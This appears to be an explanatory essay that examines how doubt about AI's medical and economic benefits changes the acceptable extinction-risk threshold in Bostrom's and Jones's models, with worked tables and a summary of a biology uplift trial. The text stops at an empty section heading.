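# How uncertainty about AI's promised benefits changes the case for building it quickly

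## What is the argument for building AI quickly?

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, lead that work. Many people inside and outside these companies expect it to produce superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. People disagree about how fast the companies should go. Those who want them to slow down point mainly to catastrophe risk, the probability that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from humanity. Those who want them to keep up the pace or speed up argue that delay also causes deaths, because an AI able to cure diseases and multiply incomes cannot help people who die before it exists.

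In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. Without an operation, a patient with advanced heart disease can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. Bypass surgery may kill the patient during the operation, but if it works it brings many more years in better health. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which a person can refuse to play and stay safe. Bostrom objects that humanity has no safe option, because about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will die within decades. Whether and when to operate depends on the patient's tolerance for risk, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available. Safety research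 is like finding that surgeon, since waiting for it may make superintelligence less dangerous, but people keep dying in the meantime.

By Bostrom's formulas, building AI is worth even a high risk of catastrophe under many assumptions, and a long wait is seldom the best choice. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach advanced AI quickly and then perhaps pause before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system. He adds that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

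The comparison is a good one, but it takes for granted that a successful operation would do the patient a lot of good. A heart surgeon can quote survival rates from thousands of earlier operations and say roughly how long the survivors lived. Nobody has either figure for superintelligence. Bostrom considers a wide range of risks that the patient dies in surgery, but gives less attention to the chance that the operation succeeds and does the patient little good. A patient would see the same surgical risk quite differently after learning that a bypass might add six months of life instead of twenty years.

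Matthew Barnett (2026) gives similar advice for different reasons in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. His case rests on the faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and wider variety of products that he expects AI to bring to billions of people now alive. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not, because of the number of people who would die in the meantime. Bostrom's conclusion can hold even when the risk of catastrophe is high, because the benefits in his models are so large. Barnett thinks the risk is very low to begin with, and that delay would hardly reduce it because, in his view, technologies become safer through use.

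"Speed" in this argument means the pace of frontier development, not the rate at which hospitals, schools and firms adopt existing tools. A person can consistently want fast adoption of today's systems and slow development of the next ones. Barnett expects the big medical gains to come from general AI agents that can do many kinds of work across an economy, rather than from specialised medical tools. In a March 2026 comment, he points out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI scanners, because the scanners depended on whole industries, including large-scale helium liquefaction. He accepts that the generality of these AI agents also makes them risky.

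### What the developers promise

The most detailed promises are in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and guesses that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. His list includes preventing and treating nearly all natural infectious disease, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. In *Built for broad benefit*, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki (2026) set out OpenAI's plan by comparing AI with the arrival of electricity in rural America. They want to speed up science and economic growth, and to give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). Demis Hassabis co-founded Google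 DeepMind and heads the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs. On Isomorphic's website, he calls health the most important application of AI and describes a systematic way to design medicines for many diseases. On a *Fortune* podcast, he looked forward to "radical abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026).

None of these people simply asks for the greatest possible speed. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. Hassabis has called for a standards body for frontier AI, according to Hindustan Times' *'Future is not yet written'* (2026). Amodei describes a world in which everything goes right, but he calls his forecasts guesses. He says he talks more about risks than benefits because market forces will deliver many of the benefits anyway, whereas human choices can greatly change the risks. The developers describe how large the benefits could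 be, while Bostrom and Barnett argue from the size of the benefits to how quickly AI should be built.

### The premises, and three doubts about them

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The benefits of advanced AI would be very large.
2. They will arrive if developers build it.
3. They will reach people, and not only a few.
4. Building AI faster brings them sooner.
5. The added catastrophe risk of going faster is worth taking.

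If all five premises hold, developers should build quickly. Premise 4 matters more than it may seem to, because the whole value of the benefits is at stake only if the choice is between superintelligence and no superintelligence. If the choice is between this decade and the next, all that is at stake is what people lose by getting the benefits later.

A person can accept the conclusion without being certain of the premises. A common way to choose under uncertainty is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose an ice-cream seller can work at the beach or in the town square. The beach earns $300 if the sun shines and loses $100 if it rains, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of sun. The expected value of the beach is 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100, or $180. The square earns a certain $150, so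 the beach is the better choice. Now suppose the $300 estimate was exaggerated and $200 is more accurate. The expected value of the beach falls to $110, which makes the square the better choice even though the chance of rain hasn't changed. Similarly, a lower estimate of AI's benefits can make building it quickly the worse choice even if the estimate of catastrophe risk stays the same.

One reason for a lower estimate is exaggeration, which bears on premise 1. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls Altman "hardly a disinterested observer", even though the newsletter is enthusiastic about growth and technology. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likens many of Altman's statements to "hustles" or "pitches". Amodei himself worries that AI companies sound like propagandists when they talk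 about benefits. A claim can be true even if the speaker has an interest in it, but it needs support beyond the speaker's confidence.

One doubt about premise 2 is that superintelligence might arrive and still not produce some of the promised cures, either because biology does not permit them or because lack of intelligence was never the obstacle. Amodei himself says there is no guarantee that people could live as long as they want. A related worry is that the cures may come slowly, since, as Amodei notes, cells grow at their own speed and human trials can take years. Isomorphic Labs is a small example of slowness. By May 2026 it was aiming to start its first clinical trials at the end of that year. Hassabis had earlier spoken of the end of 2025, though he told reporters that he "misspoke" and had meant pre-clinical work (Quartz, 2026).

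Premise 4 can hold even if the benefits arrive slowly. If every cure takes fifteen years from the day superintelligence appears, building it a year earlier still brings the cures a year earlier. The wait does shrink the benefits, because fewer people now alive will live to use the cures. Premise 4 fails if something other than the arrival of superintelligence determines when the cures arrive, as when a traveller takes an earlier train to the port but still has to wait for the same ferry.

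The last doubt, which concerns premise 3, is that the benefits may not reach people. Altman and Pachocki concede that broad access "will not happen automatically", and recall that electricity reached households unevenly. Amodei writes that poverty and inequality will determine whether infectious disease disappears everywhere or only in some places. Bostrom argues that poor and sick people have the most to gain from an early launch, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. That holds only if the new medicine reaches them, and he sets aside most questions about who would gain.

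All three doubts call for a benefit discount, which reduces the promised benefit because it may not arrive, may be smaller, or may reach fewer people. This differs from a time discount, which counts benefits for less because they come later. Each doubt also weakens premise 5, since a smaller expected benefit justifies less risk.

### Whose interests count

How much a benefit discount matters depends on whose interests are counted. Bostrom's paper adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist anyway. The rival impersonal view also counts future generations whose existence depends on what people do now. Bostrom also made the best-known argument from the impersonal view, in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. As Barnett summarises it, a humanity that survived and spread through space could eventually number far more than 10²³ lives,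 so even a minute reduction in the probability of extinction is worth more than saving billions of people through faster progress.

If 10²³ lives are at stake, reducing the probability of extinction by one in a trillion saves 100 billion lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people on Earth. Anyone who accepts that calculation will reach the same conclusion even if the near-term benefits of AI are halved or doubled. On the person-affecting view, the risks and benefits fall on the same eight billion people, because AI may kill them or give them longer and richer lives. The conclusion can then depend on whether AI would give them five extra years each or five hundred.

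Barnett has two objections to letting effects on the far future settle how quickly to build AI. He argues that nobody can forecast a policy's effects over such long periods, and that people would laugh at the attempt in a debate about housing or war. He also thinks that AI systems which destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so intelligent life would continue without humans. The first objection is strong against most long-range forecasts but weaker here, because extinction is among the few events whose effect on later human generations is easy to predict. The second works only if a machine civilisation would have value of its own, which Barnett believes it could and many of his critics doubt.

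### The case for caution

People who favour caution argue that if AI's benefits arrive ten years late, everyone alive by then and everyone born afterwards can still have them, whereas extinction is permanent. Waiting also helps if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom sets out to answer, regard disaster as almost certain and want a global ban. Others would stop development even if the chance of disaster were one in ten.

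In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations, whom Bostrom's earlier work did much to bring into the discussion. He calls the paper's promise to treat them in later work a "deniability clause". He also denies that the models capture what living people want. Häggström says an average person would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, but this is a guess, and he cites no survey. Bostrom does allow for people who value each further year of life less than the one before, and finds that this makes his models only somewhat more cautious.

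Häggström's objection about consent is harder to meet, because it holds however high the estimated benefits are. A heart patient agrees to the operation, but nobody has asked the people whom AI development would affect. Häggström thinks developers should obtain the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

Häggström agrees with Bostrom that an aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, would have excellent prospects of radically extending life, but he disputes premise 5. Doubts about premises 1 to 3 are a separate objection, and they have most force for readers who accept the choice in Bostrom's paper to count only the people alive today.

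## How much risk would the benefits justify, and how does doubt change the answer?

The acceptable-risk threshold is the highest catastrophe risk at which building a technology still has a higher expected value than not building it. The ice-cream seller has a similar threshold for rain. If a sunny day at the beach earns $300, the beach is better than the square as long as the chance of rain is below 37.5%. If it earns only $200, the chance has to be below about 17%. In published models of advanced AI, the threshold ranges from 2% to 97%. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the size of the benefits and how much people would value them.

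### Bostrom's go/no-go rule

The simplest model in Bostrom's paper has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He estimates that without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, because life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He assumes that if the launch succeeds, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People who face that chance every year live for 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If the launch fails, the model assumes everyone dies at once.

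Let x be the probability that the launch fails. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so x has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At that level of risk, a person has a 3% chance of living 1,400 more years. This is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years that the person would otherwise expect.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller success, in which ageing continues and people gain only 20 years. The threshold is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. It rises to 67% if each of the 60 years after the launch is worth twice as much as a year today, and to 93% if each is worth ten times as much. An optimist can therefore reach a very high threshold by assuming either much longer lives or much better ones.

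The rule compares only average amounts of life. It also leaves out the option of launching later, after safety research has lowered the risk.

### What if the promised years may not arrive?

Bostrom's rule assumes that a launch either kills everyone or delivers the extra years. A launch could also do neither, if superintelligence left humanity alive but failed to slow ageing. A benefit discount can allow for this. Let L be what people lose in a catastrophe, which is their 40 remaining years. Let G be the gain if the new medicine arrives, which is 1,360 years, and let p be the probability that it arrives if there is no catastrophe. A launch that avoids catastrophe is then worth L + pG on average, so launching is the better choice if

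(1 − x) × (L + pG) > L

which simplifies to

x < pG / (pG + L)

When p is 1, this formula gives Bostrom's threshold of 97%. The threshold falls to 77% if the gain has a 10% chance of arriving, 25% if it has a 1% chance, and 3% if it has a 0.1% chance. Bostrom's paper does not contain the formula or the three lower figures.

These reductions are surprisingly small because G is so large. By this arithmetic, someone who is 99% sure that superintelligence would do nothing for human lifespans should still accept almost a one-in-four chance that it kills everyone. A 1% chance of 1,360 years is worth 13.6 years on average, which is about a third of the life a typical person has left. Doubt matters much more when the promised gain is smaller. If the gain is only 20 years, reducing its probability from 100% to 10% lowers the threshold from 33% to 5%.

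Superintelligence could also succeed only partly. Suppose it has a 10% chance of adding 1,360 years, a 40% chance of adding 20, and a 50% chance of adding none. The average gain is 136 + 8, or 144 years, and the threshold is 78%. The 20-year outcome is four times as likely as the 1,360-year one, but it contributes only 8 of the 144 years. So someone who thinks modest benefits are more likely than radical ones can still have a threshold that depends almost entirely on the radical ones.

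The formula also treats p and x as unrelated, although an AI too weak to stop ageing may be too weak to destroy humanity.

### Pascal's mugging

Philosophers know this problem from a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a man for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times the money tomorrow. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, so he refuses. The mugger then offers a thousand times the money, then a trillion times. If the man decides by multiplying the promised amount by the probability of getting it, and doesn't lower that probability as the promises grow, some promise will be large enough to make him hand over the wallet, even though the mugger has given him no new evidence.

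Something similar can happen in Bostrom's model. He calls 1,400 years a conservative figure because it leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying minds onto computers and keeping backups. Suppose an enthusiast replaces 1,400 years with a million years, but admits that the chance of getting them is only one in a thousand. The threshold is then 96%, almost unchanged.

The comparison is unfair to more moderate versions of the argument. People sensibly act on chances of 1% or 10% when they buy fire insurance or enrol in a trial of a new cancer drug. If someone has good evidence for a 10% chance that superintelligence could greatly slow ageing, ignoring it would be a mistake. The argument resembles a mugging when the probability is a guess and the conclusion depends almost entirely on the size of the prize. People who favour caution can make the same mistake, for example by multiplying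 a tiny reduction in extinction risk by 10²³ future lives.

One way to resist the mugger is to stop valuing every extra year equally. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails, although the simple rule treats this as a fair bet. In a later model, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, a figure based on health economics research. A life of 1,400 years is then worth about 14 times as much as a life of 40 years, instead of 35 times. With these values, the formula gives a risk threshold of 93% if the gain is certain and 56% if it has a 10% chance of happening.

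This correction is probably too small. A person with these preferences would still accept the coin flip if heads turned 40 remaining years into 102, but many people would surely refuse. Researchers also fitted the figure to health care choices, so applying it to lives of 1,400 years is a long extrapolation.

Bostrom considers a more extreme possibility, which he calls the "full cup" view, that years beyond about seventy add little to a life. If this were true, most of the gain from living longer would disappear. He rejects the view, arguing that extra years seem unattractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in return for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want another year, but much weaker evidence of how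 anyone would value a thousandth year.

A time discount has a larger effect. Bostrom tries a rate of 3% a year, at which a year of life 23 years from now counts for about half as much as a year now. The 1,400-year life is then worth about 33 present years and the 40-year life about 18, so the gain shrinks from 1,360 years to 14. The threshold is 44% if the gain is certain and 7% if it has a 10% chance of happening. Bostrom's tables are consistent with the 44% figure. If safety never improves, launching immediately is best at a 20% risk, and never launching is best at a 50% risk. Without the time discount, launching is best even at a 95% risk.

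The time discount also defeats the mugger, because it makes a million years of life worth hardly more than 33 present years. But the discount is hard to justify. The model already accounts for the chance that people die before the benefits arrive, so the 3% reflects only a preference for earlier years over later ones. At that rate, a year of life at age 80 is worth less than a quarter of a year now to a 30-year-old, which many people would call short-sighted.

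The table gives the acceptable-risk threshold on each of these assumptions.

| Chance that the gain arrives | 1,360 extra years | 1,360 extra years, with diminishing value | 1,360 extra years, with a 3% time discount | 20 extra years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 93% | 44% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 87% | 28% | 20% |
| 10% | 77% | 56% | 7% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 11% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 0.08% | 0.05% |

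Doubt about the benefits has little effect on the highest risk worth taking when the average gain, pG, is much larger than what people have to lose, L. When the average gain is much smaller than L, the highest risk worth taking is roughly pG/L, so halving the probability of the benefit halves that risk.

### Jones's first model: how long to run the AI

Bostrom's simple rule measures the benefits in years of life, but economists who study growth usually measure them in consumption, the goods and services people use. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction faster growth would justify. The figures here come from that working paper, a later version of which appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* as Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

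Jones imagines an AI that society can run for as many years as it chooses. Each year it runs raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual US growth rate, and carries a 1% risk of extinction. He chose 10% to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he says his risk figures are "completely made up". To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

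Running the AI for another year is worthwhile if the growth outweighs the risk. To compare them, Jones needs the value of a year of life. Economists often value the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so society should switch it on.

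Society should not run it forever, because a year of life becomes more valuable as people grow richer. If g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, c is consumption and u(c) is the wellbeing or "utility" that it produces, the AI should run until

u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g/δ

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. This value starts at 6, and the AI should run until the value reaches 10% ÷ 1%, or 10.

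How long that takes depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as a person grows richer. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so utility has a ceiling. In Jones's model, an average American's utility is now 6 and that ceiling is 7, so even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better.

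With log utility, the AI should run for 40 years, which makes consumption 55 times as high and carries a 33% total risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it should run for only 4.5 years, which raises consumption by 57% and carries a 4% total risk. With γ = 3, the total risk is about 2%.

If AI produces growth of 5% instead of 10%, the risk still costs 6% of consumption each year, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones gets the same answer when he keeps growth at 10% and doubles the yearly risk to 2%, because g/δ is 5 in both cases. Only this ratio matters to the decision, so overestimating growth by a factor of two is as serious as underestimating the risk by a factor of two. The answer is also the same if growth is equally likely to be 10% or zero and society has to choose in advance how long to run the AI, because average growth is then 5%.

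The example also shows that the answer can depend heavily on expected growth. With log utility and the same yearly risk, a planner who expects 10% growth accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction, while a planner who expects 5% accepts no risk.

### Jones's second model: longer lives as well as growth

In Jones's first model, AI makes people richer but doesn't lengthen their lives. His second model adds medical advances. Society now chooses once between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it, and adoption carries a one-off risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate may also fall to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

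Jones adds up everyone's future utility, counting later years for somewhat less. With γ = 2 and his other assumptions, the total for each person now alive is

7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g)

where m is the yearly death rate and g is the growth rate. Without AI, this comes to 350 − 25, or 325. Growth of 10% raises it to about 342. The threshold is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%. If the death rate also halves, the total is 458 and the threshold rises to 29%.

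In this model, even infinite consumption, starting immediately, would justify only a 7% risk of extinction if people lived no longer than they do now. By the same formula, halving the death rate would justify a 26% risk, even with no extra growth. Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units". An extra year of life is worth nearly as much as any other year, but extra consumption adds little because people already have almost all the well-being that consumption can provide.

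Jones's planner also counts people who are not yet born. But the figures are the same if the planner counts only people alive today (a person-affecting view) and discounts their future utility by 1% a year.

Jones assumes that the medical gain is either certain to happen or certain not to. The table extends his model to cases where the gain is uncertain, and to a case where AI raises growth to only 3%. Only the 29% and 4.9% figures appear in his paper.

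| Chance that AI halves the death rate | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold with 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 27% |
| 50% | 19% | 16% |
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |

In this model, doubt about the medical gain matters much more than doubt about growth. If growth is certain to be 10%, cutting the chance of the medical gain from 100% to 10% lowers the threshold by 21 percentage points. If the medical gain is certain, cutting growth from 10% to 3% barely changes the threshold. Doubt about growth is important only for someone who expects no medical gain, because the same cut in growth then lowers the threshold by more than two-thirds, from 4.9% to 1.5%.

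Discounting the benefits for doubt has a much larger effect here than in Bostrom's simple rule, because Jones's medical gain is a doubling of life expectancy and Bostrom's is a 35-fold increase. Jones's gain can also become huge if the planner hardly discounts the future. In one version, which combines a very low discount rate with infinite consumption and a halved death rate, the risk threshold reaches 91%. By the same formula, it would still be about 52% if the medical gain had only a 10% chance of happening. As in Pascal's mugging, a small chance of a huge gain justifies a large risk, and in this version that result depends on a population that keeps growing faster because fewer people die.

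### Objections to the models

#### Growth would continue without AI

In Jones's first model, the economy grows only while the AI runs. Houlden's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), instead lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI. With utility close to logarithmic, 10% growth from AI and a 1% yearly risk, the best length of time to run the AI then falls from 37 years to 15. With γ = 2 or 3, it falls to zero. If AI produces growth of 30% a year, this change makes only a modest difference.

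The objection is right about the first model, and it makes doubts about growth more serious. AI should get credit only for the growth it adds. If growth with AI turns out to be 5% instead of 10%, the growth AI adds falls from 8 percentage points to 3, a drop of more than half. Jones's second model already includes 2% growth without AI, so the 4.9% and 29% thresholds do not need the same correction.

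#### The choice of utility function

Log utility and γ = 2 give such different answers that the choice of γ needs a justification. Jones favours the higher values because, if γ is 1 or less, a planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion with a more optimistic view of growth. They expect that a fully automated economy could eventually grow about as fast as computing power, which has historically increased by 20–30% a year. Even so, they find that a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to build AI this capable if some extinction risk remains. Only a utility function with no upper limit overturns this result in their model.

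There is also a good argument against a fixed ceiling. Houlden mentions the economist Philip Trammell's point that new products let money buy things it could not buy before. A king a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics at any price. If AI leads to equally important inventions, it could raise the ceiling. If it raised the ceiling in Jones's second model by a tenth, from 7 to 7.7, the threshold with 10% growth and no medical gain would be about 14% instead of 4.9%. This strengthens the case for speed, but makes it depend on another uncertain benefit.

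*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (harsimony, 2024), a LessWrong post, puts people's measured risk aversion, γ, at about 1.5. At this middle value, the threshold in Jones's second model is about 10% for growth alone and 34% if the death rate also halves. Medicine still matters more than growth here, but the difference disappears as utility approaches the logarithmic case, where Jones's threshold with both benefits is 57%. Cutting growth to 3% would lower that threshold to 34%, and removing the medical gain would lower it to 35%, so doubts about growth and medicine matter about equally for people who think extra wealth keeps its value.

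The acceptable risk also depends on how we value a larger population, because lower death rates mean more people are alive at once. harsimony compares several ways of valuing population in a world where AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk is 52% if every additional person counts in full, 36% if each additional person counts for less as the population grows, and 8% if that value falls faster. The 36% is especially shaky because it values population by its logarithm and harsimony sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's population has the same value as extinction.

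harsimony also warns that counting every person in full leads to ruin if society has to make such choices repeatedly. Houlden gives a simple version of the problem. Anyone who maximises expected welfare should accept an even chance of extinction in return for slightly more than doubling total welfare, and should then accept the same gamble again. After ten such gambles, humanity would have less than one chance in a thousand of still existing.

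#### Extinction may be worse than the same number of separate deaths

Bostrom and Jones treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Bostrom writes in a footnote that his catastrophe risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Jones acknowledges the assumption in his conclusion and adds that many people see the two cases differently and might want lower thresholds.

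Read this way, Bostrom's rule would permit a launch that is certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, chosen at random, and gives the survivors 1,400 years each. The launch passes because it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Almost nobody would approve of it. A defender of the rule can reply that deliberately sacrificing some people to benefit others is different from taking a risk that everyone shares. That difference may explain why the sacrifice seems so wrong, but it does not show that extinction is only as bad as the individual deaths. The survivors of the sacrifice could still have children and continue what earlier generations began, which would be impossible after extinction.

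A strict person-affecting view leaves out those children, since they don't exist yet. But people alive now can care about what happens after they die. Häggström, for example, says he cares about future generations. A planner who respects such preferences can give extinction extra weight while still counting only people who exist today.

If E is this extra loss, measured in the same units as L, the threshold becomes pG / (pG + L + E). Suppose people regard the end of humanity as ten times as bad as losing their own 40 years, so that E is 400. If the gain of 1,360 years is certain, the threshold falls from 97% to 76%. With a 10% chance of the gain, it falls from 77% to 24%, and with a 1% chance, from 25% to 3%. Concern about extinction therefore has its greatest effect on people who already doubt the benefits.

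## If AI disappoints, do its dangers shrink too?

Anyone who doubts the promised cures because they doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to find them should doubt the dangers too. At the start of his 2023 paper, Jones writes that the benefits and risks are correlated, because the world in which AI greatly raises living standards also seems to be the one in which it is most dangerous. Adding this correlation to the threshold formula, x < pG / (pG + L), shows that only some doubts about AI should change a person's view of whether to build it.

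### Why general scepticism cancels out

Let q be the probability that AI becomes powerful enough for both large benefits and catastrophe. Suppose that otherwise nothing much happens, and people live out their remaining L years. If AI does become powerful, it kills everyone with probability x. If it doesn't kill everyone, people gain G extra years with probability p. Building AI then gives the average person an expected

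q(1 − x)(L + pG) + (1 − q)L

years of life. Not building it gives L years. The difference between the two is

q[(1 − x)(L + pG) − L]

Building is better if this difference is positive. Because q multiplies the whole expression, a smaller q brings the difference closer to zero but never turns a gain into a loss. The condition for building is still x < pG / (pG + L), whatever the value of q.

Suppose people have 40 years left, and a powerful AI would add 20 years but carry a 20% risk of a fatal catastrophe. Someone who is sure that AI will become powerful expects 0.8 × 60, or 48 years, which is 8 more than without it. Someone who gives AI only a 10% chance of becoming powerful expects to gain 0.8 years, but should still prefer to build it. If the risk is 40% instead, the first person expects to lose 4 years and the second 0.4, so both should prefer not to build it.

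Population size cancels out of Jones's first model in the same way. Each person gains from faster growth and would die in a catastrophe, so a larger population increases the total gains and losses proportionally without changing how long society should run the AI.

In this calculation, x is the risk if AI becomes powerful, which is higher than the overall risk. Someone who puts the overall risk at 10% and the chance of powerful AI at 50% believes a powerful AI would have a 20% chance of killing everyone. Comparing the 10% with the threshold would be a mistake, because the 10% is discounted for the chance that AI stays weak and the benefits are not. People who favour caution make the opposite mistake if they discount the cures for that chance but leave their estimate of the overall risk unchanged.

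The value of q affects how much to spend on safety, though not whether to build. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to a person whose life is valued at $10 million. Someone who thinks powerful AI is half as likely would estimate half the overall risk, and by the same arithmetic should pay only $50,000 to remove it.

### Doubts that apply only to the benefits

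Now suppose that AI is certain to become powerful, but clinical trials are so slow, or access to the new medicine so poor, that people have only a 10% chance of getting their 20 extra years. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, building AI gives them an expected 0.8 × 42, or 33.6 years, which is 6.4 fewer than they would have without it. Building AI is now the worse choice, although it was still the better one when the 10% was the chance of AI becoming powerful.

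Many real doubts mix the two, because catastrophe and cures may require different levels of ability. Jones's slides describe two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. Humans could lose control of an AI more powerful than they are, or malicious people could use AI as a tool, for example to design a deadly virus. An AI able to take control from humanity could probably also do most of the research that the promised cures require, but one that can only help a terrorist might not be able to.

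Suppose AI has a 50% chance of becoming dangerous and a 25% chance of becoming both dangerous and able to extend lives. Dangerous AI would then have an even chance of being able to extend lives, so p is at most 50%. With a gain of 20 years, the threshold falls from 33% to 20%. The opposite would be true if fairly weak AI could cure diseases, since people might then get many of the benefits with little risk of catastrophe.

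### Do weak links slow the benefits more than the harms?

A weak link is a step that AI has not sped up and that limits the output of the whole process. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links will delay the economic benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". A desktop computer now gives its user about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but users are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. Large economic gains require AI to take over nearly all such steps, whereas breaking a single step may be enough to do serious damage. Jones's slides give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because one seal failed. He worries that a criminal could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

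Suppose a company's product depends on ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going right. All ten go right only about 35% of the time, so a saboteur who needs just one to go wrong succeeds about 65% of the time.

If Jones is right, doubts about how quickly AI will pay off mostly concern the benefits alone. They lower p without lowering x, which weakens the case for building quickly.

One reply is that attackers also have weak links. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept part of Jones's argument, that an attacker can use a new AI without waiting for a large organisation to adopt it. But they point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from a text. If an attack needs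 ten difficult steps, failure at any one of them can stop it, as with the company's product. Governments can make these steps harder, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products.

### Evidence from a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with the practical steps. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

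Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate, from 12% to 27%. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

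The trial could have missed a real effect of AI. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner. Combining the results from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

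Still, the trial is good evidence that practical laboratory work held back beginners who might attempt an attack. Such work also slows medical research, so in biology some of the doubt about AI's benefits should apply to its harms too. It may even slow the harms more than the benefits. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists get more from AI than beginners do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Drug companies employ many trained scientists, and most terrorist groups probably have few. Jones expects the reverse, and this reasoning does not apply to an attacker who is already an expert.

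### Evidence from software

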